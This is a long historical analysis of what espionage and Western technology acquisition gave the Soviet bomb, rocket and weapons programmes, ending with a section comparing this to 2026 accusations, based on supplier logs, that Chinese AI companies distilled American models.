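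The archives and participants' accounts also don't show how the Soviet program would have gone without espionage. Holloway thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb without intelligence, only more slowly, but notes that the project was still small when the war in Europe ended. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin made the bomb the state's first priority two weeks after Hiroshima. The public news that the American bomb worked may have affected the date of the Soviet bomb more than any stolen document did.

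### The hydrogen bomb: misleading secrets

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light ones, usually deuterium and tritium, which are heavy forms of hydrogen. Fusion needs so much heat and pressure that designers use an atomic bomb to start it.

The first American design, Edward Teller's "classical Super", was a cylinder of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb at one end. In 1950 calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues showed that igniting the deuterium would take huge amounts of tritium. A reactor that made one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead. The calculations also showed that even if the deuterium ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than the reaction supplied it. In 1951 Ulam and Teller found a design that worked. Radiation from an atomic bomb, the first stage, compresses a separate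 capsule of fusion fuel, the second stage, to very high density before the fuel ignites.

Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946 and could only have known the classical Super, so Bethe thought his information was useless to the Soviets. Teller replied that the two designs were closer than Bethe supposed, and that Fuchs had worked with the mathematician John von Neumann on an early scheme that used radiation to compress the fuel. Wellerstein and Geist point out that both men had a stake in the argument. If Fuchs had given away something valuable, Teller had been right to demand a faster programme and J. Robert Oppenheimer had delayed the country by opposing it, but if the information was worthless, Oppenheimer had been right.

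The Soviet record supports Bethe, with one qualification. In 1948, after Fuchs had passed on an account of the Super, the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study a hydrogen bomb. Zeldovich's group received the intelligence, but Igor Tamm's did not. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, thought of the Sloika, or "layer cake", a ball of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel inside a shell of ordinary explosive. The Soviets tested it on 12 August 1953, and it released the energy of 400,000 tons of TNT, about a fifth of it from fusion. The classical Super, which the Soviets studied in parallel, never became a weapon.

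This is as close to a controlled comparison as the history of espionage is likely to offer, and the group without the secrets produced the bomb. But Fuchs's message had prompted the leadership to set up both groups, so the secrets were useful as a warning even though they were wrong about the design.

American publicity also prompted Soviet action. Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb programme in the summer of 1949, but Beria, who was busy with the atomic test, did nothing. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would go ahead with its own. Beria at once asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February.

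### Fallout and the two-stage bomb

How the Soviets arrived at their own two-stage bomb is a harder question. They tested it on 22 November 1955, only three years after the first American two-stage test, known as Mike. It released the equivalent of 1.6 million tons of TNT at half its designed power.

Hirsch and Mathews suggested that the Soviets learned the secret from Mike's fallout. In strongly compressed fuel, neutrons are packed so densely that a uranium nucleus can absorb many of them in quick succession, which leaves unusually heavy atoms in the fallout. American scientists found two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. Anyone who collected the debris and measured the proportions of heavy isotopes could have inferred that the fuel had been highly compressed, and Bethe called compression the key to the whole design. He thought the Soviets would have needed about three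 years to get from that clue to a bomb.

A precedent supported the argument. Bethe said British scientists told him in 1960 that they had found the principle by studying debris the Americans had given them from the 1955 Soviet test. But Hirsch and Mathews showed only that the Soviets could have learned the secret this way, and acknowledged that they did not know whether the Soviets had.

Soviet weapons scientists answered in Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996), in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. The Russian physics journal that published their reply had printed a translation of the American article in 1991, hoping to provoke one. Documents that have come out since then support them on three points:

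- After Stalin's death in March 1953, officials told his successor, Georgy Malenkov, that Mike had probably involved some fusion. They were not certain, and they gave no figure for its power.
- By the spring of 1954 Soviet aircraft were collecting debris over China and the Soviet Union. Analysts could tell from it that the new American tests were thermonuclear, but according to Holloway they did not work out anything about the design.
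- Early in November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials wrote to the Soviet leadership about the coming test. They did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, and thought it likely only because the American explosions were so large.

The authors of the 1955 letter would have known the answer if they had taken the idea from an American source.

The documents also suggest how the Soviets arrived at the second stage. In January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov wrote a short memo with a sketch of a heavy box, with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a Sloika at the other. Ordinary explosive could not compress the Sloika enough, so the obvious remedy was to use an atomic bomb instead. Wellerstein and Geist argue that the Sloika, which American scientists had written off as a dead end, led to the Soviet second stage.

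Holloway thinks the American tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1954 seem to have triggered the discovery, but the memo predates them. Wellerstein and Geist think the Soviets first expected the atomic bomb's shock wave to do the squeezing and turned to radiation later, so news of the tests could have encouraged them to finish an idea they already had.

De Geer (2018) reports in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that a retired Soviet intelligence officer, Vladimir Barkovsky, spoke about Fuchs at a conference in Russia in 1996. Barkovsky said that he had collected papers from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948, and that they included the radiation scheme Fuchs had worked out with von Neumann. He also showed sketches from it. If he was right, the Soviets had the central idea of the two-stage bomb almost six years before Zeldovich and Sakharov wrote their memo.

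Having the scheme does not seem to have helped the Soviets much. The Americans had it in their files from 1946 and did not see how to use it until 1951. The Soviets may have had it from 1948 and taken longer. Zeldovich had read Fuchs's material and may still have remembered something useful in 1954, and no document could rule that out.

Barkovsky's talk also weakens one of Wellerstein and Geist's arguments for independence. They reason that the Russian security services would have claimed credit for the hydrogen bomb if they could, since this would have discredited Sakharov, who had become the country's most famous dissident. But Barkovsky, an officer in those services, did claim at least a share of the credit.

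The remaining theory is that the Soviets had a second, undiscovered spy at Los Alamos. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman argued this in a book that historians called sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). The Soviet documents contain nothing to support the theory, and the letter of November 1955 is hard to reconcile with it.

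### German engineers and Soviet rockets

The Soviet rocket program received German hardware and experts in bulk. Mick's *Serving Two Dictators* describes Allied task forces hunting for German specialists before the war ended. The main target was the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. The United States got Wernher von Braun, most of the leading designers and parts for about a hundred missiles. The Soviets got the German factories and test sites in their zone and a less senior group of engineers. In October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 German specialists from several industries and sent them east with their families. They included Helmut Gröttrup, who had worked on the V-2's guidance and control.

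Sergei Korolev, who had been building rockets in Moscow since the early 1930s, led the Soviet engineers. Like Khariton, they began with a copy. The R-1, their version of the V-2, first flew in 1948, and in making it Soviet factories learned to produce materials and parts they had not made before. The V-2 surely saved the engineers years at this stage, because they had built nothing of comparable size.

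The Germans' part shrank quickly after that. The Soviets kept most of Gröttrup's group on an island in a lake north-west of Moscow, gave them design studies, and did not let them into Korolev's bureau. Most had gone home by the end of 1953. Korolev's R-7, the rocket that put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957, weighed about twenty times as much at launch as a V-2. It used clustered engines and boosters, which no German missile had flown with.

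Many Americans credited the Germans anyway. Five days after the launch, President Eisenhower told reporters that the Russians had captured all the German scientists at Peenemünde, the V-2 development centre, in 1945. In fact the most important of them had surrendered to the Americans and were building missiles for the US Army in Alabama.

Returning engineers could easily have contributed to this mistake without lying. Western interrogators questioned many of them, who could describe in detail the captured factories, the early V-2 launches and their own designs, but could say little about Korolev's work because they had not seen it. An analyst who counted up their reports would have had much evidence about the German contribution and almost none about the Soviet one.

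### The quarrel over credit

Soviet witnesses had similar blind spots, and they also had interests of their own. Under Communism, the official line was that Soviet scientists had built the bomb with no help from intelligence. In the early 1990s, former KGB officers began to say that their agents had made it possible, and the physicists were furious. *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, presented material from Barkovsky on the spies' contribution. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the idea that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists was responsible for the first bomb. The scientists also published secret records of the project to show what they had done.

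Some Soviet bomb scientists had not known about the spies. Kurchatov could not reveal where his information came from, so he passed on stolen results as suggestions and became known for his extraordinary intuition. Other scientists assumed that a parallel Soviet team was working on the same problems. When the truth came out, people who believed they had solved a problem themselves learned that Kurchatov and Khariton had already had the answer. Flerov, who gave a low estimate of the time saved by spying, was one of the scientists who had not been told. He also told his British visitor that the spies were getting too much attention and that it was time his comrades' work got some recognition.

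Khariton's estimate is more persuasive. He had read the documents, and as chief designer he had more to gain than anyone from playing them down, yet he gave the highest figure. His claim that the Soviets developed the hydrogen bomb "absolutely independently" deserves more caution, because he gave the interview partly out of anger at KGB officers who were claiming credit for that bomb too. Barkovsky's testimony leans the other way, since he had collected the papers from Fuchs.

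Even a declassified document can reopen the same dispute. Pavel Sudoplatov, a retired Soviet spymaster, alleged that leading Western physicists had knowingly given secrets to the KGB. A newspaper then reported a declassified paper from 1945 in which a Soviet physicist questioned Niels Bohr, the Danish Nobel laureate who had worked with the Manhattan Project, and Kurchatov assessed the answers. The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB* reported that the head of the Russian state archives took the paper as proof of Sudoplatov's story, while the Russian intelligence service said that talking to a Soviet visitor did not make Bohr an agent.

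In the same dispute, the service's deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, sided with the physicists on the main point. He said Soviet scientists had done most of the work and could not have understood the stolen information if they had not already been close to the answer. Trubnikov had good reason to praise his own agency, so his concession is more credible than most of the claims on either side.

The best evidence is what the participants wrote at the time for readers who already knew the secrets, such as Kurchatov's reviews of the stolen reports and the letter of November 1955, because they were not arguing with anyone about credit. But the published documents are not a neutral selection. Much of the record comes from the Russian weapons establishment, whose scientists began publishing it to win an argument with the spies over credit.

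## Soviet records of Western technology acquired

The papers of the Soviet bomb project became public four decades after the events, but Western governments learned much sooner about the technology that the Soviet Union collected in the 1970s. In 1981 French intelligence gained a source inside the KGB who photographed thousands of its documents. Together with other material, these documents showed what Soviet weapons designers had asked for, what they had received and what their ministries claimed to have gained from it.

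### From a request to the annual report

The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, brought together the ministers in charge of the Soviet defence industries. It coordinated the development of every Soviet weapon and also kept a national shopping list of Western technology. The Director of Central Intelligence described the procedure in the secret 1984 estimate on space technology. The Pentagon gave the public its own outline a year later in a white paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Taken together, the American accounts describe these steps:

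1. Engineers in research institutes and design bureaus read the foreign technical literature and asked for a document, a sample or a machine they had seen mentioned.
2. Their ministry, one of 12 taking part, passed the request to a clearing house called the Technical Center, which compiled and ranked the requests. The VPK approved the final list.
3. Each approved request named the item, its priority, the ministry that wanted it, the likeliest source and the most that collectors could spend.
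4. The VPK assigned the request to one or more collectors. These were the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), the East European services, the trade ministry, the Academy of Sciences and two state committees.
5. The Technical Center recorded what arrived and sent it to the ministries, whose institutes reported every month on the results.
6. The VPK turned the ministries' evaluations into an annual report for the head of government and the Communist Party's Central Committee. The collectors' headquarters received copies.

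The requests could be very specific. In the mid-1970s the ministry that built large computers asked for documents on three models in IBM's 370 series. In the early 1980s the electronics ministry wanted a memory-chip tester made by the American company Fairchild. Collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design. The Pentagon thought this had saved them several hundred man-years of work. The VPK was willing to pay more than 50,000 roubles for papers on the control system of the American space shuttle, and more than 1.25 million for a Mark 46 torpedo.

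### The Farewell dossier

Weiss, who had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council since the Nixon years, described the leak in *Duping the Soviets*. He had long suspected that the Soviets had a master plan, but his evidence was mostly anecdotal. One Soviet visitor had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples during a tour of Boeing. About a third of a 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. Officials who set priorities for the intelligence agencies replied that there was no evidence of such a plan.

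Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in the KGB's Directorate T, supplied the evidence. The KGB had set up the directorate in 1970 to collect science and technology. Vetrov evaluated what its field officers, known as Line X, brought in, so he saw the summary reports as well as the stolen papers. He gave the French, who code-named him Farewell, about 4,000 documents, the names of more than 200 Line X officers and more than 100 leads to people they had recruited. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The KGB discovered Vetrov's spying after the police arrested him for a stabbing, and he was executed in 1983.

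Weiss reported that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests. According to the Pentagon, the VPK's collectors as a whole met about a third of theirs each year, in full or in part. Both figures could be right, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would meet about 70 per cent of any one year's requests within three years.

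Weiss was less reliable on what the leak did to the Soviets. He wrote that the heart of their technology collection "crumbled and would not recover" after Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources. Assessments at the time described much less damage. In November 1984 the American agencies judged that counterespionage had reduced the effectiveness of secret collection "to some extent". In September 1985 the Pentagon still expected the Soviets to meet more than 5,000 requests in their 1981–85 plan, up from 3,500 in the previous plan.

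One likely reason is that the dossier came from the KGB and exposed Line X best. For five important defence ministries, including those for missiles and military communications, the GRU probably met two to ten times as many requests as the KGB. An account based mainly on KGB files would overstate the KGB's share of Soviet collection.

The dossier also led to a deception. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, that the United States use the Soviet shopping list to supply Line X with doctored goods. By his account, faulty chips got into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines into a gas pipeline. If so, some of the acquisitions that Soviet ministries recorded in the early 1980s had been sabotaged. Weiss also said the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design. But the 1984 analysts dated the Soviet decision to copy the American shuttle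 to 1973–74, eight years before Weiss's proposal.

### What arrived and how much of it they used

The CIA published a first account in the spring of 1982, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted in *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). The CIA described a "massive, well planned" national programme without naming the VPK, and conceded that the Soviet gains were difficult to quantify. The Pentagon's 1985 white paper gave statistics without naming their source, but many came from the Soviets' own internal evaluations, of the kind the VPK collected.

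| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requests met in full | More than 3,500 | 1976–80, total |
| Requests issued | More than 3,500 | Each year, early 1980s |
| Western hardware obtained | More than 30,000 pieces, about 50% used | 1976–80, total |
| Technical documents obtained | More than 400,000, about 20% used | 1976–80, total |
| Military research projects that benefited | More than 4,000, later more than 5,000 | Each year, late 1970s and early 1980s |
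| Projects whose technical approach changed | About 100 | Each year |
| Research costs saved | 1.4 billion roubles | 1976–80, total |
| Money set aside for collection | About 500 million roubles | Each year, late 1970s |

The number 3,500 refers both to the requests that collectors met in five years and to the requests that the VPK issued in one year. The white paper has no total for requests issued in 1976–80. Soviet officials judged only 5 to 10 per cent of the requests met to be among the most significant for military research, or 35 to 70 a year.

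The share of documents used matters as much as the number collected. Soviet institutes used about 80,000 of the documents in five years and left some 320,000 unused. An analyst who saw only the deliveries would have overestimated the number of useful documents fivefold.

The industries that received the most hardware also did not gain the most from it. The chemical industry ranked second among the 12 in pieces of hardware received but tenth in roubles saved, while aviation ranked sixth in hardware and second in savings. The industry that made tanks and electro-optical equipment saved the most, and the Pentagon noted that the Soviets already equaled or surpassed the West in tanks. This is what absorptive capacity would predict, since engineers who knew more could make better use of foreign documents.

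### What counted as a benefit

The Pentagon claimed that virtually every Soviet military research project benefited from Western technology. If so, "benefited" is too broad to distinguish projects that depended on foreign help from those that merely consulted it. Soviet rules help explain why the claim covered so many projects. Officials compared every major project with the best Western equivalent before approving it, and engineers had to repeat the comparison at several stages of design, so few projects could get through without some foreign documents in their files.

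The white paper divides the benefits into four kinds, in the order of priority the VPK gave them:

- Western material changed the technical approach of about 100 projects a year, or improved the way factories made weapons.
- It prompted several hundred new research projects a year on subjects the Soviets had not been considering.
- It raised the technical level of several thousand projects a year.
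- It shortened or removed stages of more than a thousand projects a year.

Western technology changed the direction of a hundred Soviet military projects, or roughly one in fifty. That is at most 2.5 per cent of a total of more than 4,000, or 2 per cent of more than 5,000. Adding the new projects raises the share to perhaps a tenth, if "several hundred" means about 300. The Soviets valued these benefits most, but the typical benefit was an improvement to something that Soviet engineers were already doing in their own way.

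The foreign material could still have been important despite these shares. A hundred redirected projects a year could include the most important weapons in the programme, and avoiding a dead end may be worth more than a dozen small improvements. But even people alarmed by the losses did not believe that the Soviet arms industry was built on Western designs, as the figure of 4,000 benefiting projects might suggest on its own. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984), a very hostile account, American intelligence experts thought that the Soviet Union could develop a large modern arsenal without copying. The Pentagon thought the Soviets were already adequate in nearly all the important military technologies and now needed the West mainly for innovation. It did, however, give Western equipment most of the credit for their advances in microelectronics.

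### Savings and costs

Soviet ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs over five years. The VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year to buy Western hardware and documents, which would have come to 2.5 billion over the same period, almost twice the claimed savings.

That comparison is too harsh on the programme. The fund was a reserve, and the white paper does not show how much of it the collectors spent. They met only about a third of the requests each year, so they may have left much of the money unspent. If they spent less than 56 per cent of the fund, the programme saved more in research costs than it spent, leaving aside the pay of the intelligence officers. The savings figure also left out capital costs, such as buildings and equipment, and probably consisted mostly of salaries and bonuses. Officials also counted each saving for one year only. When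 Western fibreglass technology saved 20 million roubles a year in making air tanks for submarines, they added 20 million to the total, however long the benefit lasted.

The figures could also overstate the savings. The Pentagon warned that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important, though it thought these figures conservative on balance. The annual report also went to the collectors' headquarters, which had budgets to defend.

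Hanson, a British economist who studied Soviet trade, read some of the Soviet espionage files in the mid-1980s. His background makes him a useful second reader, and his reading was independent of the Pentagon's interpretation. However, he stressed that he was describing only the files he had been allowed to see, and he could not check whether someone had selected them to make a point.

The yearly growth of about 15 per cent in requests to the VPK may partly reflect how little it cost designers to ask, though the Pentagon took it as a strong sign that the Soviets still relied on the West. Hanson describes a similar incentive in ordinary Soviet imports. Factory managers liked foreign machinery because domestic suppliers were often late and careless, and because the plan supplied the funds for any item planners had approved. A designer who sent a request to the VPK was probably in much the same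 position, since a national fund paid for it.

Hanson also noted that planners usually raised an enterprise's targets every year. A ministry might therefore understate a large saving to avoid a tighter deadline or a smaller budget next time. Because ministries had reasons both to overstate and to understate savings, and no one independently audited the figures, the 1.4 billion roubles is better read as a rough order of magnitude.

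Savings of 280 million roubles a year across 4,000 projects average 70,000 roubles per project. The Pentagon equated almost half a billion roubles of savings with more than 100,000 man-years of research, or about 5,000 roubles a man-year. At that rate, the average project saved about 14 man-years of work.

Converting roubles into dollars caused further confusion. The Pentagon valued a rouble at about $2.80 when the Soviets were buying hardware and documents, and at about $1.60 when they were paying researchers. The total savings for 1976–80 come to about $2.2 billion at the research rate, while the yearly collection fund comes to $1.4 billion at the purchasing rate. Grier (1985), in *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons*, reported the fund's $1.4 billion as the amount the Soviets saved each year, about three times the average annual saving in the white paper.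 But he also quoted a congressional source who warned that the dollar value might be much less.

### The F-18 radar and the time saved

The best single case in the white paper is the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter, which finds targets and guides weapons to them. Soviet engineers used documents on it as the technical basis for the "look-down/shoot-down" radars of their newest fighters, which let a pilot find and attack aircraft flying below him. They adopted American methods of designing components and processing signals, and used the documents to write specifications for jamming equipment. Documents on the F-18 and F-14 also led them to start two long-term projects on a new air-to-air missile.

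Soviet aviation and radar officials estimated that the documents saved about five years of development and about 35 million roubles, or $55 million. That is 500 times the average saving per project. The Pentagon called this one of the most successful exploitations of Western technology ever, so it shows the most that one set of papers could do and is a poor guide to the rest.

The F-18 case is strong evidence of copying because the Soviets recorded which document they used and what they took from it. The estimate of five years saved is less certain, because it depends on a guess about how long the same engineers would have taken alone. The engineers knew the state of Soviet radar better than any American analyst could, but they were also judging their own programme for a superior who wanted results.

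The Pentagon reported that, across all projects, Western technology saved the Soviets up to two years on advanced-stage research and up to five on early-stage research. But it also wrote that the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons "remains about the same". The Soviets seem to have used the time they saved to build better weapons and start new projects rather than to finish sooner. Their development rules may partly explain this. Designers normally had to use technology that was already proven when a project entered development, and anything that arrived later had to wait for the next version. Saving five years in the laboratory might therefore not bring a weapon into service any earlier, so the time saved on a component is a poor guide to the time saved on a weapon.

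### The $100 billion claim

Soviet figures sometimes brought American estimates down. The CIA's public paper of 1982 included the case of William Bell, a radar engineer at an American defence firm who sold more than 20 secret reports to a Polish intelligence officer for $110,000. The CIA predicted that the reports would save the Polish and Soviet governments hundreds of millions of dollars. In 1985 the Pentagon put the Soviet saving at several tens of millions of roubles, probably between $50 million and $150 million at the exchange rate it used for research. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the CIA's was a forecast and included Poland.

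According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, "conservative estimates" presented to Congress by the end of 1984 were that Western technology had saved the Soviet Union far more than $100 billion in military research and development. The magazine did not say what period the estimates covered or how they were made.

The white paper's savings total of $2.2 billion is about a forty-fifth of that, but it covers five years and only items that passed through the VPK. The larger claim covered every kind of technology transfer, open and secret, and may have gone back to the 1940s. The white paper also describes a second Soviet programme, which bought factory equipment in bulk, often through dealers who evaded export controls. By the early 1980s it had supplied more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microchips. The savings total excludes this trade, which the Pentagon thought was probably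 worth far more than the VPK's purchases.

These differences could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The Soviets saved about $640 million in 1980, the best year in the series. At that rate, saving $100 billion would have taken more than 150 years. The $100 billion claimed is also twice what American agencies thought the Soviets had spent on legal imports of Western machinery and technology since 1970. Savings can exceed the price of the machines that produced them, but nobody seems to have published a calculation showing that these did. Without one, the figure is evidence of how strongly some officials felt about the losses, but not of their size.

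### Who collected it, and how

American officials gave three accounts of how important spies were, but the accounts did not measure the same thing. In a secret draft of February 1982, the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) classified acquisitions by method, attributing the "overwhelming share" of militarily significant technology to clandestine acquisition and illegal trade. The public version a few weeks later classified them by who carried them out, and attributed the overwhelming majority to the Soviet and East European intelligence services. The Pentagon reported in 1985 that these services had helped meet 60 to 70 per cent of all VPK requests, and about 90 per cent of those the Soviets considered most significant.

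The same services collected much that was not secret. The Director of Central Intelligence noted that Soviet officials treated every acquisition for the VPK as an intelligence operation, regardless of who made it or how. A GRU officer who picked up the printed proceedings of a conference was credited with meeting a request. The Soviets ranked some conference material among their most significant acquisitions. The most valuable of this material came from an international radar conference, where the GRU obtained improved circuit designs for satellite radars. The Pentagon estimated that about 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified.

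The 1984 space estimate is therefore a better guide to methods, because its analysts ranked espionage separately from the other channels. They placed it first in value per item but behind open sources overall. That ranking covers only space technology, while the white paper covered everything from tank guns to submarine batteries. The Pentagon found that about 76 per cent of the most significant acquisitions across all 12 industries were probably classified, embargoed or otherwise controlled by Western governments, although most of what the Soviets collected overall was not.

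The date when the Soviets obtained Western documents can be a poor guide to when they decided to use them, as the space shuttle shows. By 1971 they had extensive American data on the shuttle, but the aviation ministry's engine institute took little interest. In 1973 the institute was translating hundreds of English-language documents on it, and analysts inferred from this and from construction at the factories that the Soviets decided to copy the shuttle at about that time. Tracking only the documents leaving the United States would have dated Soviet interest at least two years too early. The institute's translation orders were better evidence, but Western analysts learned of them only from someone inside the Soviet system.

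## Records of Chinese access to American AI models

Vetrov's documents came from the Soviet side, which was collecting the technology, but most of the public evidence about Chinese AI companies comes from the American suppliers. American companies run their best models on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so they can log who sent which questions. In 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling these models on a large scale, and the most detailed accusations came from such logs.

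### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had complained about the Chinese company DeepSeek since early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to a House of Representatives committee about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A disclosure quoted by Just Security alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". Seven more accusations came by the end of September.

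| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Scale alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| 23 April | White House science office | China | "Industrial-scale" campaigns |
| 10 June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts |
| July | White House science adviser | Moonshot AI | Distillation behind the Kimi K3 model |
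| 8 September | NSA, FBI and CISA | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.AI | "Billions of tokens" since 2024 |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Seven Chinese developers | About 190 million exchanges by five of them |
| 30 September | OpenAI | Moonshot AI | "Wide-scale" distillation |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and does not sell access to them in China, gave its first figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed 13 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Metadata from the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their services. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model,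 MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, officially accused China of stealing AI secrets. He argued that distillation let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

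Anthropic made its June accusation against Alibaba in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported. Alibaba did not immediately comment. The fullest Chinese answer came from Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic also accused in September. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder".

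The July dispute was about Kimi K3. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* recounts that Moonshot released the model and claimed it was on a par with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model. American officials attributed its quality to distillation. In Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026), researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some praised the model's technical innovations. On 27 July the Chinese government in turn accused American firms of training their models on Chinese examples, according to an AFP story, Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

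The three agencies made the strongest claim in their advisory of 8 September, writing that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The next day, China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis. It accused Washington of a double standard and, as Chen and Li reported, threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

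Two days after the advisory, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI), Xiaomi and SenseTime to the companies it had already named. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and had presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period. In the Chinese business press, Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) led with the allegation that Chinese users' data had leaked to an American model.

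The last accusation of the month came from a second supplier, OpenAI, which said that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models to improve its own (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### What account logs show

Logs are good evidence of access because a company can count and date the requests it answered, and sometimes work out who sent them. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thought there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were distilling American models. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported detecting it.

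Logs also show what the users wanted to learn. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and on tool use, in which a model operates other software. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and such grades can serve as the scores for reinforcement learning. The VPK's shopping list was similarly useful to analysts because it showed where Soviet designers thought they were behind.

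The totals are harder to interpret. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by a Washington think tank, added the February and June disclosures to reach 44.8 million exchanges and described the company figures as lower bounds. Anthropic's September counts for five companies alone come to about 190 million.

Most of the increase came from Alibaba. The exchanges counted in Anthropic's June letter, described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, averaged 640,000 a day from 22 April to 5 June. The September report gave a total of 151 million for May to July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million came after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Alibaba would then have more than tripled its daily use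 after Anthropic complained to the Senate. But part of that growth may reflect Anthropic getting better at recognising Alibaba's traffic.

The totals can miss some transfers and include exchanges that contributed nothing to a Chinese model's training. Anthropic can only count what it notices on its own service. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and those would not appear as SenseTime's requests. If Moonshot's total of 23 million includes the customer requests it forwarded, part of that total came from serving customers. Moonshot kept at least some of the forwarded exchanges for training, but Anthropic did not give the share. Most of Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges were requests to tidy up reasoning transcripts that Zhipu had already collected.

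Forwarding also affects another kind of evidence. Anyone who rated Kimi on the basis of a forwarded answer was in fact rating Claude.

### From access to use

A log of answers sent does not normally show what the recipient did with them. Soviet institutes used only about a fifth of the documents that collectors obtained, and Chinese companies could likewise have trained on only a small share of the exchanges they collected.

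In some of the Chinese cases, however, the logs also cover model development, because engineers used Claude as an assistant while building their own models. SenseTime used it to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba used it to help with its model-development infrastructure and with research on model design. Anthropic could therefore see some of the recipients' own work, whereas Western governments needed a spy to see such work in the Soviet case. Anthropic concluded that Alibaba had used Claude's transcripts to help train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, but it did not publish the records behind this conclusion, so outsiders have to trust its judgment.

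Chinese publications provide separate evidence of use. Reuters reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the Chinese military had used American models' outputs to train their own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). Researchers describing their own methods have no obvious reason to claim falsely that they relied on American models. But these were military research projects, and they reveal little about how Alibaba or Moonshot trained their leading models.

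Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (Lambert) that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to serve as a teacher for Kimi K3. Consistent with this, Anthropic reported in September that the Chinese campaigns had mainly targeted its older Opus models. The exchanges from the last weeks of Moonshot's count also came too late to train K3, because the count runs to the end of July and Moonshot released K3 during that month.

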